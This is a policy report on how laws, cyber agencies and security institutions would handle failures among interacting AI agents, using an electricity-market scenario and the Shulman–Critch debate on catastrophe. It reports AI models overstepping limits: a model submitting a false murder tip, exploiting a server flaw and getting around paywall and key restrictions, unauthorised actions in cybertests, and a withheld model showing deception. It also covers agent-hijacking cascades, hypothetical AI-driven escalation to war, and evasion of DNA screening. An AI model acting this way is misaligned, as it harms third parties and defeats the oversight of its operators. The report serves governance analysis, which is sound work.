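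The law also leaves developers a lot of choice. The bill requires them to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but does not prescribe particular standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation (according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*), or 0.1% of the minimum damage that counts as catastrophic.

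New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law. It shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Faster reporting would help with a spreading attack, but ordinary trading by fifteen separate companies would still not be reportable.

Both laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so pre-emption (federal law overriding state law) would require an act of Congress or a court ruling that existing federal law already overrides the state rules. If Congress removed the duties in these two laws without replacing them, US regulators would lose much of their power to make developers disclose information.

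### What China requires

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services that produce text, images, sound, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, enforces the measures with other ministries.

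The measures exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A chatbot that advises households on their electricity bills would need to comply, but an agent that only trades for its own company would not. This makes sense for rules aimed largely at public content, and it leaves trading agents to energy and cybersecurity regulators.

### What guidance and company policies add

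Voluntary guidance deals with interacting agents more directly than these laws do. Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what their agents can access, make named people accountable for them, test agents together as well as separately, and monitor them after launch. This is sensible advice for a company that runs several agents, but the electricity companies could each follow it without discovering that fifteen of them had chosen the same model.

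In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including their security, identity and how they work together. Its standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator requires them. A common form of identification would help the market operator trace an agent to its owner, but would not show whether the group was about to make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues list both standards for agent identity and methods for evaluating groups of agents among the remaining gaps.

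The leading laboratories also have safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These mainly set out which dangerous abilities to test for, such as helping to make biological weapons, and which safeguards a model needs if it has them. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that interactions between agents may have effects "not foreseen in current risk management frameworks". Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, so they are partly acknowledging a gap in their own employer's framework.

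Companies mostly check their own compliance with these frameworks, with some help from outside evaluators. California's law adds some external pressure by prohibiting developers from lying about whether they are following their published frameworks, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. A published promise to test how agents interact would therefore carry some legal weight. But the law does not require that promise, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the change within 30 days.

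### Whether rules aimed at models miss too much

Goemans and colleagues argue that rules aimed at models work best when a model's abilities depend mainly on how its developer trained it. They become less effective as more ability comes from "non-model gains", meaning improvements that do not come from the underlying model. These take three main forms:

- **More computing while the model works.** With a new method for combining many attempts at an answer, a small model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as some larger reasoning models.
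- **Better surrounding software.** Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools for reading and testing code, and found a previously unknown security flaw.
- **Access to special assets.** A government could give a model classified data that its developer never had. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training computation.

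All three can appear after the developer finishes testing. The developer can try to anticipate them, but it cannot test every combination of tools, data and computing power that customers might use. Once someone works out how to build better software around the model, others can copy the method cheaply.

Wide use can add what Goemans and colleagues call "diffusion effects", including the dangers of model monoculture and cascades. They acknowledge that even the current size of these effects is hard to measure. Their best evidence is about what a single enhanced system can do, so it gives stronger support to the claim that tests before release miss abilities than to any estimate of the danger from interacting agents.

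One objection is that the underlying model limits what extra tools and computing can achieve. Many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the most capable systems need the best models, more people will be able to do dangerous things as cheaper models improve. They want to supplement rules for models, not replace them. Developers have an interest in sharing responsibility with their customers, but that does not make the argument wrong.

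Starting with developers is also practical. If the shared electricity model has a serious fault on 1 percent of days, a correction that halves that rate protects all fifteen companies at once, and a regulator could secure it by dealing with one developer instead of fifteen traders. Across the economy, supervising perhaps a dozen developers is far easier than supervising the millions of organisations that use their models.

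Better models can reduce some interaction failures too. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a short warning as a defense against self-spreading messages, and a developer could build that warning into every copy of its model. The developer could also train its models to refuse to fix prices, although a company that wanted higher profits might then choose a competitor's model.

Rules for developers are weakest in cases like the last one, where agents serve their owners well but the owners' interests conflict. Correcting a model helps much less there than when agents share a mistake or are too easily misled. In the transmission line example, a more reliable agent would still reserve extra capacity.

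Rules for developers are therefore worth having even if interaction is the main concern, but they cannot replace rules for the markets and networks where agents interact. Developers also have information that is needed in those markets. For example, the developer of the shared model may be the only party that knows how many electricity companies use it.

### Applying the five questions to the electricity traders

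The table applies the five questions to the six o'clock shortage. It assumes that the shared model is powerful enough for the rules to apply and, in the EU, that its developer has signed the code.

| Question | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over all parties? | Over the developer, but with few duties for the companies | Over the developer only |
| Would it see the failure? | Only if someone connects the blackout to the model | Probably not, because the blackout is not a listed incident |
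| Could it identify who is responsible? | It could examine the model, but not easily divide the blame | Only with information from outside the reporting system |
| Could it act in time? | Not during the shortage | Not during the shortage |
| A remedy that works? | Correction, recall or fines, if the developer broke the rules or the model poses a systemic risk | Fines if the developer broke its reporting or transparency duties |

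In the EU, AI law and energy law together come close to covering all the parties. The AI Office can also ask a developer that has signed the code what it knows about how customers have built the model into their systems. The answer could reveal, before anything goes wrong, that fifteen traders depend on one model. But the AI Office would have to think to ask about electricity, and then find a lawful way to warn the market operator without exposing business secrets.

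The operator would still have to handle the emergency, because reports that arrive after two, ten or fifteen days can only help prevent later blackouts.

Even the strongest remedy, withdrawing the model, needs preparation. If the developer withdrew it suddenly, fifteen agents would stop trading at once for companies that supply 825 of the region's 1,100 megawatts. Until those companies had another model or enough trained staff to take over, the region might be safer with the faulty model under strict limits than with no traders at all.

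## Testing what security institutions already cover

A regulator ordering a developer to withdraw a faulty model has days to prepare, but an attack or a failure that spreads between companies may leave only minutes to respond. Cyber agencies, police and armed forces deal with such emergencies, and some governments have added institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Each body's options depend on its legal powers, who warns it, and how quickly it can act.

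### Who can order a company to disconnect

Cyber agencies mostly give advice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cannot order a private company to do anything, though sector regulators can fine essential services for poor security. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies, but not to an electricity company. Australian law goes further. As a last resort, ministers can authorise the Australian Signals Directorate to disconnect the computers of a company that runs essential infrastructure and cannot or will not deal with a serious cyberattack.

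The SolarWinds attack is a good test of how quickly security institutions detect and respond to threats. In 2020, Russian government hackers hid malicious code in updates to a network management program, and about 18,000 organisations installed them. A private security firm discovered this only in December, some nine months after the first infected updates. CISA then acted quickly, ordering federal agencies to disconnect the program by noon the next day, but thousands of private companies had to decide for themselves what to do.

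EU law requires energy companies to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. An agency that received similar warnings from fifteen companies could spot a pattern that no single company could see. Faster reporting would help, because 24 hours is a long time in a market that trades every five minutes.

These agencies already expect more work. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, but AI lets them do it faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale.

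### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate published the most direct official advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies warn that a single compromised agent can set off a cascade by spreading false information and exploiting other agents' trust.

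In one scenario, a company gives its purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on what it tells them. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, and so gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, refusing access to any agent missing from a trusted register, and limiting each agent to what its task requires. People should approve any action that would be hard to reverse, and the agent should not decide when it needs approval. The agencies also suggest having several agents approve an action of moderate importance, but that would add much less protection if they all ran on the same model.

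Above all, they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Trading a region's electricity does not seem low-risk, so companies that took this advice literally might not have deployed the twenty agents. But the advice is not binding, and a company that follows it can lose business to one that doesn't. Like Singapore's framework, the guidance would not reveal the shared model.

### What the UK's hardest hacking test found

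The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within a government department, tests what AI models can do before those abilities cause harm. In December 2026, it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its researchers did not deliberately leave a way into the network, and they switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The results below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

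| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Breaking into networks like this one at all twenty electricity companies would take $3,360 of computing at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, and the attacks could run at the same time.

Real companies might be harder targets than the simulated network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that the network had no security staff to notice or respond to an attack, and that a setup error gave the models more internal access than the institute intended. The NCSC warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It still thought the latest models could "perhaps likely" compromise some British company networks, especially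 those that fall short of its basic standards.

The test also shows the limits of the institute's power. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model later that month. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for hacking, a rating it reserves for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The public version has safeguards, so releasing it was not necessarily reckless. But if the institute had thought the safeguards too weak, it could only have said so, because governments need a separate legal power to stop a release.

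The warning is still useful. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet and to fix weaknesses in the rest within hours instead of days. It expects models that anyone can download to reach similar ability during 2027, which gives defenders a rough deadline. After that, developers could not cut off an attacker who had downloaded a copy.

Zero Energy tests one model against a network with no active defenders, so it cannot show what happens when agents from several companies interact. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out in 2025 that no framework required or even enabled AI developers to test their agents together. It proposed neutral test environments where models from different developers could interact.

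### How long it took to notice a false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description of the suspect, although the page had no description.

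The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police described the delay as two months and called it "unacceptable".

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions to reach data that required payment or a digital key. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. It judged that the cases it had found did very little harm.

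More serious incidents also took months to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of hacking tests for cases where Claude had broken into real systems. The search found three. In August, Anthropic realised that it had missed some records, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then ran an automatic scan of 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out without finding anything else as serious.

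A similar problem occurred when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic deserves some credit for looking for these cases and publishing them, but they should have been relatively easy to detect, because one organisation held the records of each test. None of them involved agents from several companies. If agents from twenty companies caused harm together, an investigator might have to persuade all twenty to hand over their records. The EU code's reporting deadlines would not speed up that search, because they start only after detection.

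### What police and armed forces can add

Police can seize servers and arrest people, usually after a victim reports a crime and a judge approves a warrant. International cases take time. Emotet was a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread other malicious software. German police began investigating it in August 2018. Police in eight countries took over its servers in January 2021, but the network was running again by that November.

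Armed forces can also attack servers abroad without the host country's consent, though this may be illegal or provoke retaliation. In 2020, US Cyber Command disrupted Trickbot, another network of hijacked computers, but its operators soon recovered.

Both kinds of institution need to identify a target, which is hardest when harm comes from many places. OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but agents running on thousands of hijacked computers in forty countries would be more like the Emotet botnet. There would be nobody to arrest if fifteen honest companies caused a blackout by trusting the same forecast.

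### How defensive agents could start a conflict

SIPRI describes how AI agents could accidentally draw two states into conflict. One state uses an agent to break into the other's networks, and the other uses an agent to defend them. The attacking agent learns that bolder attacks get it further, and the defending agent learns that attacking the intruder's computers protects its network better than waiting. Each agent serves its own government well, but together they can escalate until the attacks do serious real-world damage.

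This is an argument about incentives rather than a finding. A government could prevent the spiral by forbidding its agent to strike back without permission, but getting permission takes time. If the agents respond to each other every ten seconds, they can make 180 moves in the half hour it might take to get two leaders on the phone.

A third country could also become involved. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so a defending agent that strikes back might disable an uninvolved hospital that had poor security. The hospital's government would see this as an attack by a foreign state.

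Crisis hotlines help leaders explain such mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Moscow, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year. But a hotline only works if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

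An explanation also has to be believable. A leader who had ordered an attack would deny authorising it, just as a leader whose agent had exceeded its orders would. In Payne's simulated crises, accidental escalation looked deliberate to the other side. A government could make its denial more credible by immediately switching off the agent and sharing the records, but it might be reluctant to reveal how its cyber weapons worked.

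### Why a human with the final say may not be enough

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use these weapons. Neither commitment allows anyone to inspect another country's systems.

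The word "informing" makes the 2022 promise much broader. Suppose an AI system combines satellite images, radar and intercepted messages, concludes that an attack is probably under way, and offers the president three responses, all of which involve launching missiles. The president makes the final decision, but the system has already determined what the president believes is happening and limited the responses that seem possible to missile launches.

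In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not detected any. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

Petrov's judgement mattered even though he did not have the final say, because he controlled what his superiors heard and could compare the alarm with evidence from a separate source. An AI system that merged every source into one confident summary might hide the disagreement that made him suspicious. Suppose satellites and radar each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. If one AI model interprets both, and on one day in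 a thousand has a fault that makes it misread both as showing an attack, this will happen about a thousand times as often.

AI could also make a false alarm less dangerous. A system that checked an alarm in seconds might give a president several more minutes to think, and it could suggest responses that tired advisers had missed. Whether it helps depends on details that a general promise of human control does not specify. For example, someone should be able to see evidence that the system has not processed, and waiting should always be an option.

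### Checking DNA orders before anyone ships them

Biological weapons offer a better opportunity for control, because someone has to make the organism before it can infect anyone. One way to start is to order its DNA from a company. In 2018, a Canadian team reported rebuilding horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA.

A careful DNA supplier uses software to compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, and an expert reviews any matches. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the DNA. If they don't, the supplier can refuse the order without any special legal power.

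Screening DNA orders can work whichever agents were involved. Suppose one agent designs a virus, a second finds a DNA supplier and a third arranges payment. As in the experiments that combined safe models, each agent may seem harmless when tested alone. The supplier does not need to know about any of them, because it checks the DNA itself. It also has time to do so, since making and delivering DNA usually takes days.

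Screening of DNA orders has serious gaps. In 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported ordering pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 suppliers. They used simple tricks to disguise the orders, and 36 of the suppliers sent the DNA. They worked with the FBI and ordered pieces that were not dangerous by themselves.

AI can disguise dangerous sequences too. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins so that they might still work but would look unfamiliar to screening software. After improvements, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. If an attacker ordered twenty different designs, each with a 3 percent chance of getting past the software, the chance that at least one would get through is 46 percent (1 − 0.97²⁰), if the chances are independent. A single supplier would probably become suspicious after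 refusing nineteen orders from one customer, but if the attacker split the orders among twenty suppliers that did not share their suspicions, each would see only one order.

The law has been weak here. The US screening framework of 2024 covered only buyers who used federal research money. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised or replacement version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Members of a voluntary industry group agree to screen, and by a common estimate they supply about 80 percent of the market. An attacker can look for a supplier in the other 20 percent, so the group would not necessarily stop 80 percent of attackers.

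Some attackers could avoid DNA suppliers, because laboratories can buy machines that make short pieces of DNA, and some dangerous organisms exist in nature or in laboratory freezers. Even so, screening every order would remove one of the easiest routes. An attacker would still need the skill to turn the DNA into a working virus, and any mistake would help the defenders.

This is the best case for controls on physical chokepoints, the few places through which a dangerous activity has to pass. These controls work before anyone has to trace an agent or decide who was to blame. Most other failures, such as price wars and the spread of false reports, have no such chokepoint because they require no special materials.

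### An attack on the electricity market during a cold spell

Electricity also has chokepoints, because power must pass through switches that people can operate by hand. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

Suppose a cold spell raises the region's demand from 1,000 to 1,080 megawatts, leaving 20 to spare. An attacker finds a flaw in the software around the shared model and hijacks all fifteen agents that use the model. At 6 p.m., they withdraw every offer for the next five-minute round. That removes 825 megawatts, so the remaining five companies can supply only 275. The speeds below are rough estimates.

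| Who could act | What they could disconnect | How fast | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic switches on the grid | Whole districts | Within seconds | Only that supply has fallen below demand |
| Market operator | All twenty agents, by suspending trading | Minutes | That the offers make no sense |
| Electricity companies | Their own agents | Minutes, if staff are on duty | That something is wrong with the agent |
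| Developer of the shared model | Agents that run on its servers | Minutes to hours | Which customers the attack affects |
| Cyber agency | Company computers, where the law allows it | Hours to days | That the company cannot cope |
| Police or armed forces | The attacker's servers | Days to years | Who and where the attacker is |

The fastest responses need the least information. The operator can suspend trading without knowing whether it faces a criminal, a foreign state or another bad forecast, but anyone who wants to punish the attacker has to find out which it is.

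After suspending trading, the operator must still tell the fifteen companies to keep their power stations running. If three staff make the calls and each call takes two minutes, they will have completed six calls and secured 330 megawatts when the new round begins after five minutes. The region then has 605 megawatts and is still short by 475, which is 44 percent of demand. Depending on the country, automatic switches can disconnect roughly a quarter to half of demand to save the rest of the grid, so the region might or might not avoid a total collapse. The staff will have reached all fifteen companies by the tenth minute. If the companies had agreed in advance to keep generating whenever offers suddenly disappeared, the operator would not have had to call them first.

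Even a quick response can leave people in danger. During a freeze in Texas in February 2021, power stations failed and the grid came within five minutes of total collapse. Operators prevented the collapse by cutting power to millions of people, some for days, and the state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

The attack would be worse if it reached the power stations and substations, which the trading agents cannot control. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by remotely opening switches at three electricity companies. Workers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and power returned within hours. In December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at about thirty Polish wind and solar farms during cold, snowy weather. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating.

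Manual recovery depends on having enough people. If the attacker opened switches at 200 substations, twenty crews spending an hour at each would need ten hours to close them all. Recovery would take much longer if the attack had also destroyed large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace, or if neighbouring regions needed the same crews and spare parts.

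## Judging whether existing institutions would prevent a catastrophe

Nobody could repair the damage from a catastrophe that killed most people or permanently ended human control, so governments would have to act before it was complete. Researchers with similar expectations about future AI systems disagree sharply about whether governments would act in time.

### Why governments might step in

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, made a strong case for optimism in 2021, replying to Critch's story of the production web. He wrote that major powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and that they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. He argued that if AI systems were aligned well enough not to lie blatantly to their own principals, each government's AI advisers would warn it that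 war or unregulated AI could kill everyone, including its leaders. The advisers would also help each government stop an AI company that tried to overthrow it.

Shulman thought countries could strike a bargain because so few of them matter. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. That would put their combined share at about 42 percent, but his world total seems to adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, while the other figures do not. At market exchange rates, the world economy was about $85 trillion in 2020, so their share was closer to two thirds. Countries this powerful could pay for expensive precautions and still stay ahead of everyone else.

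Shulman compared the problem to avoiding nuclear war rather than to slowing climate change. Cutting carbon emissions mostly benefits other countries and later generations, so each government would rather leave it to others. But a leader who helps prevent extinction saves his or her own life. The one exception Shulman allowed was that AI might let tiny companies and countries match the superpowers before anyone could block them.

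Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, was also more optimistic than Critch. Critch had scored areas of research by how much they would help to prevent human extinction. He gave 1 out of 10 to teaching AI systems people's preferences, because companies have strong reasons to do that anyway, and 8 out of 10 to making AI systems and their makers accountable. Shah thought he and Critch might agree about companies' incentives and differ mainly over whether society's default responses would be good enough. Shah was "a lot more optimistic" that they would be. He still estimated a 10 percent risk of an existential disaster from AI systems that do not try to do what people want, if nobody made special efforts to protect the long-term future.

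In 2023, Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, predicted that society would respond more strongly as AI became more capable. He worried most that governments might act aggressively but design their rules badly. He saw no strong evidence that alignment was hard enough to require an indefinite worldwide pause. A critic replied that there was no strong evidence against needing one either, and that a moratorium had not been under consideration at Britain's AI Safety Summit that year.

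Three years later, Barnett seems to have been right to expect a response and to worry about its design. The EU and California have since passed AI laws, but these deal with interaction between agents only in passing.

### Why Critch expected a race to the bottom

In reply to Shulman, Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom this century at 10 percent or more. In this scenario, two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology, and over whether its economic activity is safe for people, until humanity dies out without anyone intending it. He put the chance of a single actor taking over the world at no more than about 3 percent.

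These numbers are personal judgements, and nobody can check them against a record of similar events. Comparing them is more informative than looking at either alone, because it shows that Critch thought competition was at least three times as dangerous as a takeover. He also wrote that both numbers had fallen significantly in about three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss harms and governments had begun pressing for regulation. So even someone on the pessimistic side of this dispute thought institutions had already made some difference.

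Critch's deeper concern was speed. He argued that once well-aligned AI is everywhere, events will move too fast for people to monitor, so algorithms will have to hold other algorithms to account, and that current law is not developed enough to manage this. Another researcher objected that existing institutions would have AI too. In the electricity market, for example, the operator could run its own agent that reads every offer as fast as the traders make them. This is a good reply about detecting trouble but a weaker one about stopping it, because the agent could order a power station to run only if the operator already had the legal authority to do so.

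Shulman conceded that the United States and China "might well wreck the world" by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably would not. He and Critch agreed that governments might take such risks, but disagreed about whether competition could destroy humanity when AI systems served their principals well. Shulman thought competition was dangerous mainly when it pushed people to rely on badly aligned systems, so reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk.

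### A war between well-meaning advisers

Another participant in the discussion tried to describe a disaster that could happen without reckless leaders or badly aligned AI. In this "flash war", events move too fast for people to stop them.

1. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing that the systems are extremely good at making them.
2. The systems commit their own side to retaliate automatically under certain conditions. They tell their leaders about these commitments and sincerely persuade them that this is the best strategy.
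3. Something triggers the commitments, and fighting begins.
4. The leaders cannot intervene in time, or decide that the AI systems are still their best chance.
5. Each system remains unsure how determined the other side is, and they fight until humanity is extinct or civilisation cannot recover.

Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He argued that an AI system powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should also be good at forecasting the risk of war, and that an aligned one would tell its leaders about that risk. The other participant replied that leaders might see a system do well at many tasks and wrongly assume that it was also good at forecasting war. Leaders might also be able to take back control but choose not to, for fear of losing the war in the process.

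Payne's simulated crises give the reply some support, because the models' skill at predicting their opponents did not lead them to show restraint. However, the rules of the game rewarded escalation, which weakens this evidence.

Forecasts of nuclear war are also hard to rely on, because people can test a forecaster on frequent events, such as elections or harvests, but not on one that has never happened. Even a perfect forecast might not prevent a war. Suppose an adviser correctly tells a leader that standing firm in a crisis carries a 1 percent risk of nuclear war. Many leaders would accept that risk to avoid a humiliating retreat. If leaders stood firm in twenty such crises, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰).

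### Whether AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a different reason for optimism in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Turning a new method into useful products takes longer than inventing it, and organisations then have to change how they work before they benefit. Caution and regulation slow adoption further in areas where mistakes can kill. They argue that this slow adoption gives institutions time to learn from accidents. They would rather strengthen many separate defences than try to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted groups.

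Critics from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people were already adopting AI unusually fast, often without waiting for employers or regulators, and that AI could speed up its own development. Later in 2025, members of both camps agreed in a joint statement that very advanced AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that AI systems should not yet control critical infrastructure or make important decisions.

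Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. The McKinsey survey found that smaller organisations were no more likely to be scaling up agents than a year earlier, which is consistent with slow adoption. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI, on a model it had not released, and slow adoption by customers gives little protection against a failure that starts at the developer.

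### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a much larger group. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

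The experts considered 24 risks from AI and rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause within five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks ("business as usual"), and again assuming sensible, cost-effective efforts ("pragmatic mitigations"). The table shows the average chance of a catastrophe for four of the risks.

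| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race to release AI | 16.6% | 7% |

"Multi-agent risks", which include conflict, collusion and cascades, were not among the five most severe risks or the five that experts most often named as a top concern. The experts estimated a 5 to 10 percent chance that these risks would cause a catastrophe if pragmatic mitigations were in place.

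One expert explained a lower rating by calling these risks "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own", and thought ordinary controls on AI systems could deal with many of them. Others were more worried. One feared people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off when something went wrong. Another worried less about the first very powerful system than about many such systems working together. Saeri and colleagues chose these comments to illustrate different views, so the comments do not show how many experts held each view.

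If interaction mainly makes other risks worse, its modest ranking understates its importance. If hundreds of agents from different companies passed an attack along until it disabled a national grid, an expert might reasonably count that as a cyberattack. The survey also listed competitive dynamics and failures of governance separately, although both are central to Critch's argument. *Expert Survey* (2025) scored research topics by importance and tractability, and work on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked highly. This is compatible with the modest risk ranking, since a risk can be less severe than others and still be a promising subject for research.

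The percentages should be interpreted with care because the survey defined "catastrophic" more broadly than this report does. Either a financial loss of $100 billion or more than a million deaths qualified. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", which makes the finding sound more specific than it was. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. The difference in definitions probably explains much of that gap, but who responded may also matter. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

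Combining the risk estimates into one overall probability would also be misleading. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and one event could count under several of them.

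The lower numbers under pragmatic mitigations are encouraging about what governments could achieve, but they are not evidence that governments will act, because the scenario assumed that they would. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary, argues that voluntary action by developers is insufficient and that AI needs enforceable rules. This fits the experts' view that developers and governments bear most of the responsibility, but the survey had no question about which measures would work.

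### Five conditions for the optimistic case

Shulman's argument can be tested by breaking it into five conditions, though he did not present it that way.

1. AI advisers tell their principals the truth about the danger.
2. Leaders believe the advice and act on it.
3. Few enough actors could cause or prevent the catastrophe for them to reach a bargain.
4. They have enough time to reach it and carry it out.
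5. People can take back any decisions they have handed to AI.

As with the five coverage questions, if each condition independently had a 90 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only about 59 percent of the time.

However, independence is a poor assumption, and dropping it could raise or lower the estimate. The chance that all five conditions hold would be 90 percent if they always held or failed together, but only 50 percent if no two ever failed at the same time, because the five 10 percent chances of failure would then add up.

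Some of the conditions support each other. Honest advisers would give earlier warnings, leaving more time, and tell leaders which decisions never to hand over. A dishonest adviser could undermine all of this at once. Saeri and colleagues describe a similar link between institutions. Competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage and tempts them to lobby for weaker regulation, so the developers and governments that the experts held most responsible might fail together.

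Other conditions conflict with each other. The more reliable the advisers seem, the more willing leaders may be to give up the power to overrule them. Extra time helps negotiators, but it also lets more companies and countries catch up, which makes a bargain harder to reach.

The 59 percent is also not the chance that humanity survives, because the danger may never arise or something else may stop it. If there were a 25 percent chance of a danger that only this route could prevent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 10 percent (0.25 × 0.41). That equals Critch's minimum, so someone could give every step of Shulman's argument a 90 percent chance of holding and still arrive at a figure close to Critch's.

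### Testing the conditions against 2026

Honesty is not improving automatically as models become more capable. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. As an optimist would predict, OpenAI held back the model after its own tests found a problem. But such tests can miss problems, and a government would need its AI adviser to be honest even about questions whose answers nobody could check.

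Leaders also need to know they can trust what they hear. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shulman gave the example of asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI. If it recommended rules that favoured the company, a politician would have good reason to doubt it. He thought societies would need to do a lot of work on ways to test and verify an adviser's honesty.

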